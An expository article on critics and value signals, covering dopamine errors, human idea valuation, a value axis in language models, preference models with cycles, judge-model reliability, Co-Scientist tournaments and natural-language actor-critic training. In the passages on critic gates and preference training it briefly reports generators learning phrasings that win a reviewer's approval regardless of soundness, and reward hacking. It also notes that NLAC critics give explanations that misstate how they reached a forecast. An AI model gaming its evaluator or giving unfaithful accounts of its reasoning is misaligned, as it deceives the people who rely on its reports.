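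Researchers have not settled how the brain combines these signals. The striatum, a major target of dopamine, has two main output pathways, one that learns mostly from good surprises and one that learns mostly from bad ones. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* contrasts two extreme possibilities, in which the brain either adds the two pathways' values and computes one error for both, or computes a separate error for each. The diffuse anatomy of dopamine projections doesn't rule out separate errors. The simulations in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* show that even a broad, unspecific projection could in principle deliver a usable vector signal, though they don't establish that the striatum uses one.

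A young zebra finch learns its song without any outside reward, by comparing its attempts with a song it remembers. In the models of *Correctness is its own reward*, this kind of learning relies on a vector of errors. Stimulating the bird's likely critic and its likely song-error detector does produce varied responses in the dopamine area. The bird still has a fixed objective, which is to match the remembered song.

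### How people value their own ideas

Alizée Lopez-Persem, Emmanuelle Volle and their group at the Paris Brain Institute have studied how people combine originality and *adequacy*, their term for how well an idea fits its context. In *How Subjective Idea Valuation Energizes and Guides Creative Idea Generation*, Lopez-Persem, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) gave 69 French speakers a list of 62 cue words twice. Participants first answered with the first word that came to mind, and the second time they had to think creatively and find a distant but understandable association. They then rated how much they liked 197 word pairs, some containing their own answers. They rated the same pairs for originality and adequacy afterwards, so that those questions wouldn't affect the liking ratings.

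In the creative round, participants produced the answers they liked sooner and typed them faster. In the first round, they took slightly longer over the answers they liked, which counts against the explanation that people simply like ideas that come easily.

Lopez-Persem and colleagues then compared 12 formulas for predicting how much a person likes an idea, including weighted sums and a simple product. The best was

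$$L = \left(\alpha\,O^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,A^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $L$ is liking, $O$ is originality, $A$ is adequacy and $\alpha$ is the weight of originality. The exponent $\rho$ determines how much imbalance hurts. At 1, the formula is a weighted average. As $\rho$ approaches 0, it becomes a weighted geometric mean. The average participant had an $\alpha$ of 0.43 and a $\rho$ of 0.62, and so gave adequacy slightly more weight and combined the two by a rule between a sum and a product.

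Using novelty for $O$ and usefulness for $A$, these averages give the pond mud a score of 6.0, the boots 5.6, the rust 5.2 and the interviews 5.0. With the same weights and a $\rho$ of 1, the boots would score 6.01 and the mud 6.00, so the penalty for imbalance decides the winner in this example.

Participants differed in ways that can't be seen in the averages. The 29 who gave originality more weight preferred their rarer answers, while the other 40 preferred their more common ones. The first group also produced rarer answers overall, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

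Battistello, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking*, tested whether the rule holds beyond words. They asked 73 people for word associations, unusual uses of objects, and drawings that completed abstract shapes. The same formula fitted best in all three tasks, and one pair of parameters per person explained the ratings better than separate pairs for each task. The averages were again close, at 0.44 and 0.67. The paper also cites a brain-scanning study by the same group, which found that the brain's valuation system encoded how much people liked ideas as they produced them. This network tracks how much people like all kinds of things.

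A single subjective value does appear in these experiments, but the design made that likely. Participants had to report their liking on one scale, and all 12 formulas produced one number. None included a minimum standard, so the results don't rule out that some people first discard ideas that don't fit and then choose the most original one left. Liking also correlated with speed after the researchers controlled for originality and adequacy. Battistello and colleagues suggest that the remaining part of liking may be plain enjoyment, for example of how a drawing looks.

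The abilities behind novelty and appropriateness seem to be more separate than the final judgement. *Semantic associative abilities and executive control functions predict novelty and appropriateness* used data from 1,509 people. It links the novelty of ideas to skill at making associations, and their appropriateness to executive control, the ability to direct and restrain one's own thinking. It also finds different patterns of brain connectivity for the two. A critic who uses a single value can still be unreliable. In *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity*, people's ratings of their own ideas didn't always match more objective measures.

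### Many assessors, one verdict

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI built like a brain, has proposed a theory of how many values could feed one decision. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing almost nothing, and a *steering subsystem* in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which has innate reactions. The process has four steps:

1. A thought generator in the cortex proposes a thought, such as walking to the bakery in the rain.
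2. Many *thought assessors* each forecast one bodily or emotional reaction. One forecasts salivation, for example, and another shivering.
3. The steering subsystem combines these forecasts with what it can detect directly, such as low blood sugar, and returns one overall verdict.
4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and may lead to action. If it is bad, the generator tries another.

Each assessor has its own training signal. Actual shivering corrects the forecast of shivering, regardless of how the bread tastes. The value assigned to the walk can also change as soon as the person has eaten, without any new learning, because the steering subsystem combines the same forecasts differently. The vector formula allows this separation between forecasting and combining, with innate circuits doing the scalarisation. The varied dopamine signals are compatible with Byrnes's theory, but they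 also fit several others.

A related view is that human preferences are much like a critic's values, which are forecasts of future reward. The neuroscientist Read Montague has argued that people can attach reward to almost anything, including abstract ideas, and that this ability sets them apart from other animals. On this view, a person who values freedom has a critic that responds to the concept of freedom as it would to the prospect of food.

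It is hard to explain how a critic could learn such a value, and why a person who had it wouldn't just collect the reward by daydreaming about freedom. Defenders of the view point out that rodents can learn that a red light means food except when a blue light is also on. A brain could similarly learn that plans lead to rewards and daydreams don't, since imagining dinner, for example, doesn't relieve hunger.

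This is a reasonable answer to the worry about daydreaming, but it doesn't explain where abstract values come from. Hunger corrects a mistaken forecast about dinner within hours, but there is no feedback that quick or clear for a forecast about freedom, or a forecast that a strange idea will be worth pursuing. Innate rewards for other people's approval could provide the missing feedback, but then a group can teach its members to value almost anything by admiring one another for it.

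The critic's response to an experience also does not always match what a person prefers. Heroin would strongly excite most people's reward systems, yet most people don't want to take it. This reluctance may come partly from the actor's learned habits and partly from the critic, which also evaluates the prospect of addiction when the person thinks ahead to it.

### A value axis in language models

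Language models may also carry an internal forecast of success, even though they are built without a separate critic. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a forecast in the *activations* of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

They started with 300 artificial conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or a metaphor, and receives only +1 or −1 in reply. At some point between the second and sixth paragraphs, the player works out the criterion and from then on succeeds at the first attempt. Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after this discovery and compared Qwen's average activations before and after the point where the text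 met the criterion:

$$v = \text{average over conversations of}\left(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

The result, $v$, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To measure a new text, they computed how closely its activations point in this direction. On 25 criteria that they hadn't used to build $v$, this measure separated the tokens after the crucial point from those before it with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

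That test alone doesn't show that the direction represents expected success. The tokens after the crucial point always come later in the paragraph, so position could explain some of the difference. The player also already knows the criterion in this paragraph, so a good forecast of the reward should be high before the dash appears. The direction might partly represent "requirement met".

Tests on other tasks strengthen the case. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Activations lay further along the axis when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no", and asking whether the answer was *incorrect* reversed the pattern. The value also dropped just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed course.

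The axis also affects behaviour. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations made the model backtrack less and express more confidence in its answers, while subtracting it had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, adding it led to shorter solutions with fewer comments.

On 225 programming problems, the confidence value was usually higher for correct code than for code with bugs. But it separated ordinary code even more clearly from code whose variables had single-letter names, which make a program harder to read but not incorrect. A critic built on this axis could therefore prefer ideas that look familiar and orderly to better ones that don't.

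Training can also attach value to something irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from lists. Training raised the share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value among the options from 21% to 36.2%. When the researchers told 20 of these models to use their preferred words as names in programs, the models wrote fewer comments and shorter code, much as they did when pushed along the axis. The preference for a word had apparently affected the models' confidence about programming.

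This spillover suggests that different goals share at least part of one internal measure, but it doesn't show that the network has only one. Subtracting one average from another always yields a single direction, so if separate forecasts of novelty and usefulness both rose at the crucial point, the method would blend them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their games may also have added irrelevant components to the axis. They studied mainly one small model, though they found a similar direction in a 49-billion-parameter model. They also point to a related "functional welfare axis" that Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov reported in 2026.

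All the games had a definite criterion, though the player had to discover it. Jiang and colleagues measured the axis on 55,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Values were highest for narrow requests, such as extracting a figure from a text and returning it in a fixed format, and lowest for politically sensitive or open-ended ones, such as a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The model did not show this pattern before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

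## Critics that compare ideas or accept and reject them

*MindFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for generating research ideas in which a judge model, a language model that evaluates other models' outputs, compares ideas instead of giving them absolute scores. The paper argues that absolute scores from a judge model are too noisy and poorly calibrated to separate good candidates from bad ones. Similarly, people who can't say whether an idea deserves a 6 or a 7 can often still tell which of two ideas is better.

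### From comparisons back to scores

Most systems convert comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each idea $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two ideas with equal scores each win half the time, and an idea that scores 1 point higher than another beats it 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

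Chatbot developers commonly use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns scores that explain their choices, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The chatbot therefore learns from a scalar reward even though people only compared answers.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that preferences never run in a circle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds of 7 to 3 multiply, so A has to beat C 84% of the time. C can't be the favourite against A, because A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a "decisive disadvantage", since real preferences may be circular.

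MindFlow converts comparisons into numbers more directly. A judge model compares each idea in a batch with one reference idea on six criteria, and the system ranks the ideas by their wins. In a batch of five, the ideas then receive scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, minus a penalty for the computation used, so the top idea receives 1 before the penalty even if all five are bad.

### When preferences run in a circle

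Suppose idea A beats idea B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each idea wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half on average, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Three ideas that nobody could tell apart would get the same fit, so the scores don't show the cycle.

Reasonable judges can produce such a circle. On a panel of three, one judge might care about novelty and rank the ideas A, B, C. Another might care about usefulness and rank them B, C, A, and the third might care about cost and rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but the panel would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

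Game theory offers a different way to choose. Two players each secretly pick an idea, and the judge decides which idea wins. A player who always picks A will lose 70% of the time to one who picks C. But a player who picks each idea a third of the time can't be exploited. Against A, for example, this mixture wins

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.7) = 0.5$$

of the time, and the result is the same against B and C. If both players use the mixture, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*.

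Duplicates also affect the mixture less. Suppose the generator adds a reworded copy of B. A now usually beats two rivals, so its average win rate rises to 57%, while C's falls to 43%. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A first and C last, although preferences among the three original ideas haven't changed. In the equilibrium, A and C each still have a third of the weight, and the two versions of B share the remaining third.

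A loop with room in its archive can keep all three ideas. If it can test only one, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which is reasonable when each idea usually loses to another.

### Training against an opponent

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training language models towards this kind of equilibrium. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent $\pi'$:

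$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The paper illustrates the difference with three groups of people. The first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first group makes up 32% of the population and the others 34% each, answer 1 has the highest Bradley-Terry reward, so a model that maximises this reward always gives answer 1. If the first group grows to 35% and the others shrink to 32.5% each, the model always gives answer 2 instead. The equilibrium barely moves, with its shares for answers 1, 2 and 3 going from 34%, 34% and 32% to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%.

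During training, the model writes one answer and an opponent writes another, and the estimated probability of winning serves as the reward. This is still a number, but it depends on what the opponent does. The obvious opponent is the model itself. In SPPO, a related self-play method, each round changes the probability of an answer $y$ according to its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

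where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a generator proposes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C wins 55% of its comparisons with this mixture, A 50% and B 45%, so C becomes more common. That eventually favours B, which beats C, and then A, which beats B. The average over all rounds approaches the equal mixture, but the latest version of the generator may keep circling around it.

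Munos and colleagues avoid the circling with an algorithm called Nash-MD. It trains the model against a blend of the current model and the initial one, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from the initial one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates that the penalty helps because it gives the game exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest version of the model converges to this equilibrium, at least in the simplified case where the algorithm can adjust the probability of every answer separately. However, the penalty also keeps the equilibrium closer to the initial model's behavior, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find new ideas.

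Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising texts, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best version beat a model trained on an ordinary reward about 60% of the time. A model trained by pure self-play won 49% of its comparisons with that same model, and one trained only against the initial model won 15%. The researchers didn't claim that their approach was superior, because the two approaches used different learned preference models, and one of these may have been better.

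### Preference models that can represent a circle

A preference model that has to read answers in pairs is expensive, because 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the *general preference model*, which processes each answer only once and turns it into a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, answer $i$ becomes a point $(x_i, y_i)$, and the preference between two answers is

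$$s(i \succ j) = x_i y_j - y_i x_j, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(i \succ j)}}$$

If the points lie on a circle of radius 1, $s$ is the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart gives $s = 0.87$ for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each beats the next about 70% of the time, as in the example.

But this picture has no room for an idea D that beats all three. A point on the circle beats only the points less than half a turn ahead of it, and A, B and C are too spread out to fit into half a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists of numbers can solve this case, but that for lists of any fixed length, some cycle is too complicated to fit alongside an idea that beats every member of it. Their remedy is to add an ordinary score:

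$$s(i \succ j) = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic part}$$

D can now have a high $r$, while the cyclic part represents the preferences among A, B and C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences in a similar way for statistical analysis.

Experiments give these models modest support. Zhang and colleagues constructed cyclic preferences from a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of these preferences, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. This confirms that the general model can represent cycles, but only on data constructed to contain them. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

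The benefit of using the general model to train a chatbot was less clear. In all 12 comparisons with Bradley-Terry training, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was higher, but its answers were also longer. After a correction for length, the win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

Huang and colleagues retested the models on the newer RewardBench 2. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%, the general preference model 70.08% at best and their hybrid 70.95%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the best scores were 55.9%, 56.4% and 57.6%, respectively. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach with a monitor that adjusts the weights of the model's dimensions during training to suppress reward hacking.

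### How often judges contradict themselves

These small gains make sense if real judges seldom prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judge models compare answers from three chatbots at a time. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4% to 8.5% of the instructions, most often when all three chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent for 21% to 23%. When the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles in its overall preferences among the chatbots. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that a stronger judge contradicted itself less than a weaker one.

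An average can hide inconsistency in individual cases, though. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judge models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible triples of summaries formed a cycle. But between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Reversing a few verdicts to remove the cycles didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones, which suggests that most of the cycles were noise.

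Noise alone can produce a cycle. If a judge decides each of three pairs by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a quarter of triples will be circular on average. A true cycle in which each item beats the next 70% of the time, like the one among A, B and C, would give a circular result in 37% of single rounds. Distinguishing a true cycle from noise therefore takes repeated comparisons.

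Even a few cycles can change which item ranks first if a system compares everything with one fixed reference, as MindFlow does. Among A, B and C, using B as the reference puts A on top, and using A puts C on top. Xu and colleagues found that rankings of chatbots changed with the reference. Comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Bradley-Terry scores therefore seem good enough for ranking chatbots if each is compared with many others. Research ideas may be harder to rank because their novelty, usefulness and cost can conflict, as they did on the panel of three.

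### A tournament of hypotheses

Elo ratings, best known from chess, are Bradley-Terry scores on another scale:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points.

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) use these ratings for scientific hypotheses. Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several agents, all based on the language model Gemini, work on a goal a scientist describes in ordinary language. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses, and a Reflection agent reviews them with the help of web searches. A Ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs by staging a scientific debate about them. The debate format improved the rankings and made the agent less sensitive to the order of the two hypotheses. An Evolution agent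 refines the hypotheses, and the other agents receive feedback on what tends to win. According to Google DeepMind (2026), this "idea tournament" also brings in new knowledge.

Gottweis and colleagues tracked ratings across 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses were rated higher than earlier ones. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, the system's ideas were eventually rated above those of other language models and the experts' own best guesses. But the ratings came from the same kind of judge that the system uses, and feedback from earlier tournament judgments had shaped the later ideas. The ideas may have improved, or they may have come to match what Gemini rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system doesn't directly optimise the rating, which makes the second explanation less likely, but the feedback means it can't be ruled out.

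Evidence from outside the tournament is more convincing. On 11 biomedical problems, experts who didn't know which system had produced each hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact. In laboratory tests, some of the drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells selectively, and some of its proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis worked in lab-grown liver tissue. Its explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria also matched a result that researchers had found but not yet published.

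These successes show that the whole process, including the experts who took part in all three projects, can produce good hypotheses. They are weaker evidence that higher-rated hypotheses are more likely to succeed in the laboratory. To find that out, researchers would also have to test hypotheses that the tournament ranked low.

Other systems bring outside evidence into the ranking. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system for biology in which a judge model compares every pair of eligible hypotheses, gives its reasons and may declare a draw. When the evidence can't distinguish between two explanations, the system proposes an experiment that could, and the judge uses the result in later comparisons. *OmniScientist* (2025) presents ScienceArena, where doctoral students and faculty members vote in place of a judge model. Their votes produce Elo ratings for whole AI systems rather than individual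 hypotheses.

### The critic as a gate

A tournament produces a winner even when every idea is bad, so the loop also needs a gate, a critic that accepts or rejects each idea. Some evolutionary searches use a gate called a minimal criterion and let every candidate that passes it reproduce.

A gate can be accurate and still let through mostly bad ideas. Suppose that 1 idea in 1,000 is good, and that the critic passes 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, 100 are good, and 90 of these pass. So do 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. The share of good ideas among those that pass is

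$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

A critic that passed all 100 good ideas would raise the share only to 9%. Cutting the error rate on bad ideas from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 47%, as would a generator that produced one good idea every 100 attempts.

A second critic with the same accuracy can help even more, but only if it makes different mistakes. The table shows what happens to the 100,000 ideas if each has to pass both critics.

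| Second critic | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Passes 30% of the bad ideas that fooled the first | 81 | 300 | 21% |
| Identical errors | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The third row corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two critics' mistakes on bad ideas. Two judge models could easily share some mistakes, since they are trained on much the same text. Gupta and Kumar found that judges from different developers tended to be unreliable on the same documents, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 for three of their four criteria. They measured uncertainty, not shared mistakes, so these figures can't be used directly in the table, but they are a reason to doubt that a second model is independent of the first. Asking the same model again removes only the errors that vary from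 one attempt to the next.

The gate matters even more if survivors go back into the store, as in Gwern's loop. If 8% of the survivors are good, a random pair of them will both be good less than 1% of the time, compared with 79% of the time if 89% are good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that a fabricated result has to get past the reviewer only once for later runs to treat it as established. It also notes that a generator that adapts to its reviewer can learn phrasings that win approval whether or not the argument is sound. The 1% error rate would then rise as the generator learned.

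A person or an experiment is more likely than another language model to make independent errors. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system, both intend to keep a scientist involved. Experiments cost more, so it matters how well ideas are filtered beforehand. If 8% of the surviving ideas are good, a laboratory has to test about 12 to find one that works. At 89%, it usually needs to test only one or two. *Autonomous Research Agents* identified just nine systems that ran the whole cycle from idea to result and back. Seven used a mechanical check, such as running a program. Only one, a materials-discovery system that predates large language models, had outside confirmation from a physical experiment.

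## Critics that give their verdict in words

A critic that only accepts or rejects gives the generator little to learn from, and nothing at all when it rejects everything. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, measured how often this happens when a small language model learns to program from a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else. They used GRPO, a common training method in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts:

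$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ determines how much more or less likely training makes that attempt. If one of four attempts succeeds, $A_i$ is 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four fail, $A_i$ is 0 for each and the model learns nothing. In the experiment, 74% of the groups provided no learning signal. Failed programs got the same reward even though one may have been a single line away from working and another may have been nonsense.

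A written critique can distinguish these two programs, identify the faulty line and suggest a repair. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that a scalar value shows how good a situation is but not why. They call learning from such numbers "passive" because the generator must happen to produce a better action before training can reinforce it. A suggested repair can lead the generator directly to an action it would otherwise rarely have tried.

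### From self-criticism to language values

The first methods of this kind relied on prompting alone. In Self-Refine (2023), a language model answers a question, criticises its own answer and revises it. Reflexion (2023) also stores the criticism as notes, which the model can read after a failed attempt before trying again. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, reports that Reflexion reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so the model keeps only the lessons in its notes.

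In reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues replaced the value of a situation, $V(s)$, with a *language value function*, a text that describes where the situation is likely to lead and why. For a tic-tac-toe position, the text might explain that X threatens two lines and O can block only one.

Ordinary values obey the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a situation equal to the average, over the possible next steps, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The language version is

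$$V^L(s) \approx G_1\left(\left\{G_2\left(d_n,\ V^L(s'_n)\right)\right\}_{n=1}^{K}\right)$$

where $d_n$ describes what happened in the $n$th of $K$ trial steps and $V^L(s'_n)$ is the written evaluation of the resulting situation. $G_2$ merges these two texts, in place of adding the reward to the next value. $G_1$ summarises the $K$ merged texts, in place of taking an average. A language model does both jobs. It also compares the evaluations of several candidate actions and picks the most promising, and training teaches it to reproduce the evaluations and the chosen actions.

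Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, point out that this approach is hard to scale. The model has to read many attempts at once to write an evaluation, and it can only choose among the actions it has listed. They designed their method, NLAC, to avoid both problems.

### The Natural Language Actor-Critic

NLAC borrows from an older idea called *successor features*, which separates what will happen from how much it matters. Suppose that a list of features $\phi(s)$ describes each situation, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s) \cdot w$. The successor features $\Psi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of those features after action $a$, and the value of the action is

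$$Q(s,a) = \Psi(s,a) \cdot w$$

For example, an action by a customer-service program might lead on average to 0.9 completed exchanges and 0.2 broken rules. If a completed exchange counts as 1 and a broken rule as −2, the action is worth 0.5. If the company later counts a broken rule as −4, the action is worth 0.1, and the program doesn't need to relearn the action's consequences. The thought assessors in Byrnes's theory of the brain separate predicting consequences from weighing them in much the same way.

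Hong and colleagues use text in place of the list of numbers. Their method has five parts:

1. The *language successor model* reads the situation and a proposed action, and writes a short summary of how the rest of the task may go.
2. The *language Bellman backup* produces a better summary for the successor model to imitate. It looks at what actually happened next, forecasts the rest from there and merges the two, with more emphasis on the near future.
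3. The *evaluator* reads one or more summaries and writes a critique of the action.
4. The *refinement policy* rewrites the action in response to the critique.
5. *Distillation* trains the generator to produce the rewritten action at once, without seeing the critique.

A single language model does all of this with different prompts. In the experiments, one forecast and one revision per action were enough, so the critic writes its forecast and its evaluation together. The evaluation is a "Yes" or "No" on whether the action was optimal, and a "No" comes with one sentence on how to improve the action.

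In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks to make a couple of exchanges. The generator looks up her account, finds a robotic vacuum cleaner she would like instead of the item she ordered, and gets her agreement and payment details. It then proposes to modify the order, which the shop's rules allow only once. The critic predicts that this change will succeed but that a later request will fail because the shop won't allow a second modification, so its verdict is "No". The refinement policy replaces the action with a question, asking her to confirm that she doesn't want to modify anything else. Distillation then makes the generator more likely to ask this question at the same point in similar conversations.

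The critic learns from what happens after an action. Suppose the generator had modified the order straight away and the shop's system had reported success. A slowly updated copy of the model would read that report, forecast the rest of the conversation and merge the two. The critic, which is given only the situation before the action, would learn to write the merged forecast. If the second exchange fails and the task scores 0, the forecast for that step comes to include the failure. Repeated training then passes the failure back to the forecasts for earlier steps, as it does with wins in a chess program's critic.

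Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning behind a merged forecast often refers to the outcome the model has just seen. Hong and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite this reasoning as though it had expected the outcome rather than seen it. The critic learns from the edited version, so its explanations are not a reliable record of how it reached a forecast.

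### What the written critic improved

Hong and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on three kinds of task. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify a hidden object with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. In τ-bench, it handles customer requests, and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state and the model has broken none of the company's rules. The researchers trained the models on retail requests, then tested them on new retail requests and, to see whether their skills carried over, on airline requests. The third task was difficult competition mathematics.

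The comparison included two standard methods that learn from scores, PPO and GRPO. Of these, PPO has a numerical critic. Three other methods leave out parts of NLAC. Self-Distill revises actions after reading several raw attempts instead of a critique. Feng and colleagues' NLRL summarises fresh attempts instead of training a critic to forecast. NLQL has the trained critic but no rewriting, so it samples several actions and learns the one with the best evaluation. The table shows success rates in percent, with the smaller model first.

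| Method | 20 Questions | Retail | Airline | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.2 / 24.0 | 31 / 52 | 14 / 41 | 52.3 / 73.4 |
| GRPO | 18.4 / 25.6 | 32 / 49 | 11 / 39 | 52.5 / 71.8 |
| Self-Distill | 10.4 / 26.8 | 24 / 35 | 14 / 29 | 57.1 / 70.1 |
| NLRL | 25.8 / 31.8 | 25 / 44 | 16 / 31 | 53.4 / 71.5 |
| NLQL | 24.2 / 31.4 | 29 / 51 | 19 / 36 | 56.4 / 71.2 |
| NLAC | 26.0 / 32.1 | 42 / 56 | 22 / 43 | 56.2 / 72.7 |

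In 20 Questions, the three methods with written evaluations clearly beat PPO and GRPO but hardly differ from one another. Written evaluation seems to help there, whether or not the method also trains the critic or rewrites actions. Rewriting matters much more in retail, where the smaller model succeeds 42% of the time with it and 29% without it. This fits the example of Sofia Thomas, since a model that is about to modify an order may rarely ask another question first.

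The advantage shrinks with the larger model, where NLAC leads PPO by four points on the retail tasks and two on the airline tasks. With 500 test requests, chance could easily produce a two-point gap. Either way, NLAC has a practical advantage because it can learn from old attempts. A version that drew half its training examples from stored attempts did about as well as the standard one.

NLAC had no clear lead in mathematics, where Self-Distill did best with the smaller model and PPO with the larger. Hong and colleagues explain that the model takes only one action in this task, submitting a solution, so the critic has no later steps to forecast and can only judge whether the solution is right and point out errors.

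The researchers also tested the critic by itself. A separate language model read each critique and estimated the probability of success, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in actual results these estimates explained. In retail the share was 0.33, compared with 0.18 for an untrained written critic and 0.41 for a scalar critic trained on the same attempts. At the airline the shares were 0.26, 0.14 and 0.28. The scalar critic had an advantage because it was trained to make exactly this kind of prediction, and converting the critiques to numbers may have lost some of their content. Still, the written critic appears to predict success somewhat less accurately than the scalar critic but to give the generator more useful output.

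### Is there still a number underneath?

Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary scalar value can be recovered from the critiques. The proof concerns the list of numbers inside the model from which it writes a critique. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that merging two forecasts in words has the same effect on these internal numbers as the ordinary update for successor features. Training then turns the internal numbers into successor features, and

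$$Q(s,a) = f^{-1}(\text{critique}) \cdot w$$

where $f$ is the process that turns the internal numbers into text, and $f^{-1}$ reverses it.

Reversing $f$ requires recovering the internal numbers exactly from the text. A few sentences seldom distinguish a 62% chance of success from 63%, and a language model can word the same evaluation differently each time. The theorem is therefore about an idealised critic, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are hard to ensure in practice.

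The theorem also describes the map from critiques to values as monotonic, meaning a better critique always corresponds to a higher value. This requires the critiques to have an order, so Hong and colleagues assume that, in any situation, the critiques of all possible actions form a total order, in which any two can be ranked. They don't consider this a strong assumption, because one could give each critique a number for how positive its sentiment is.

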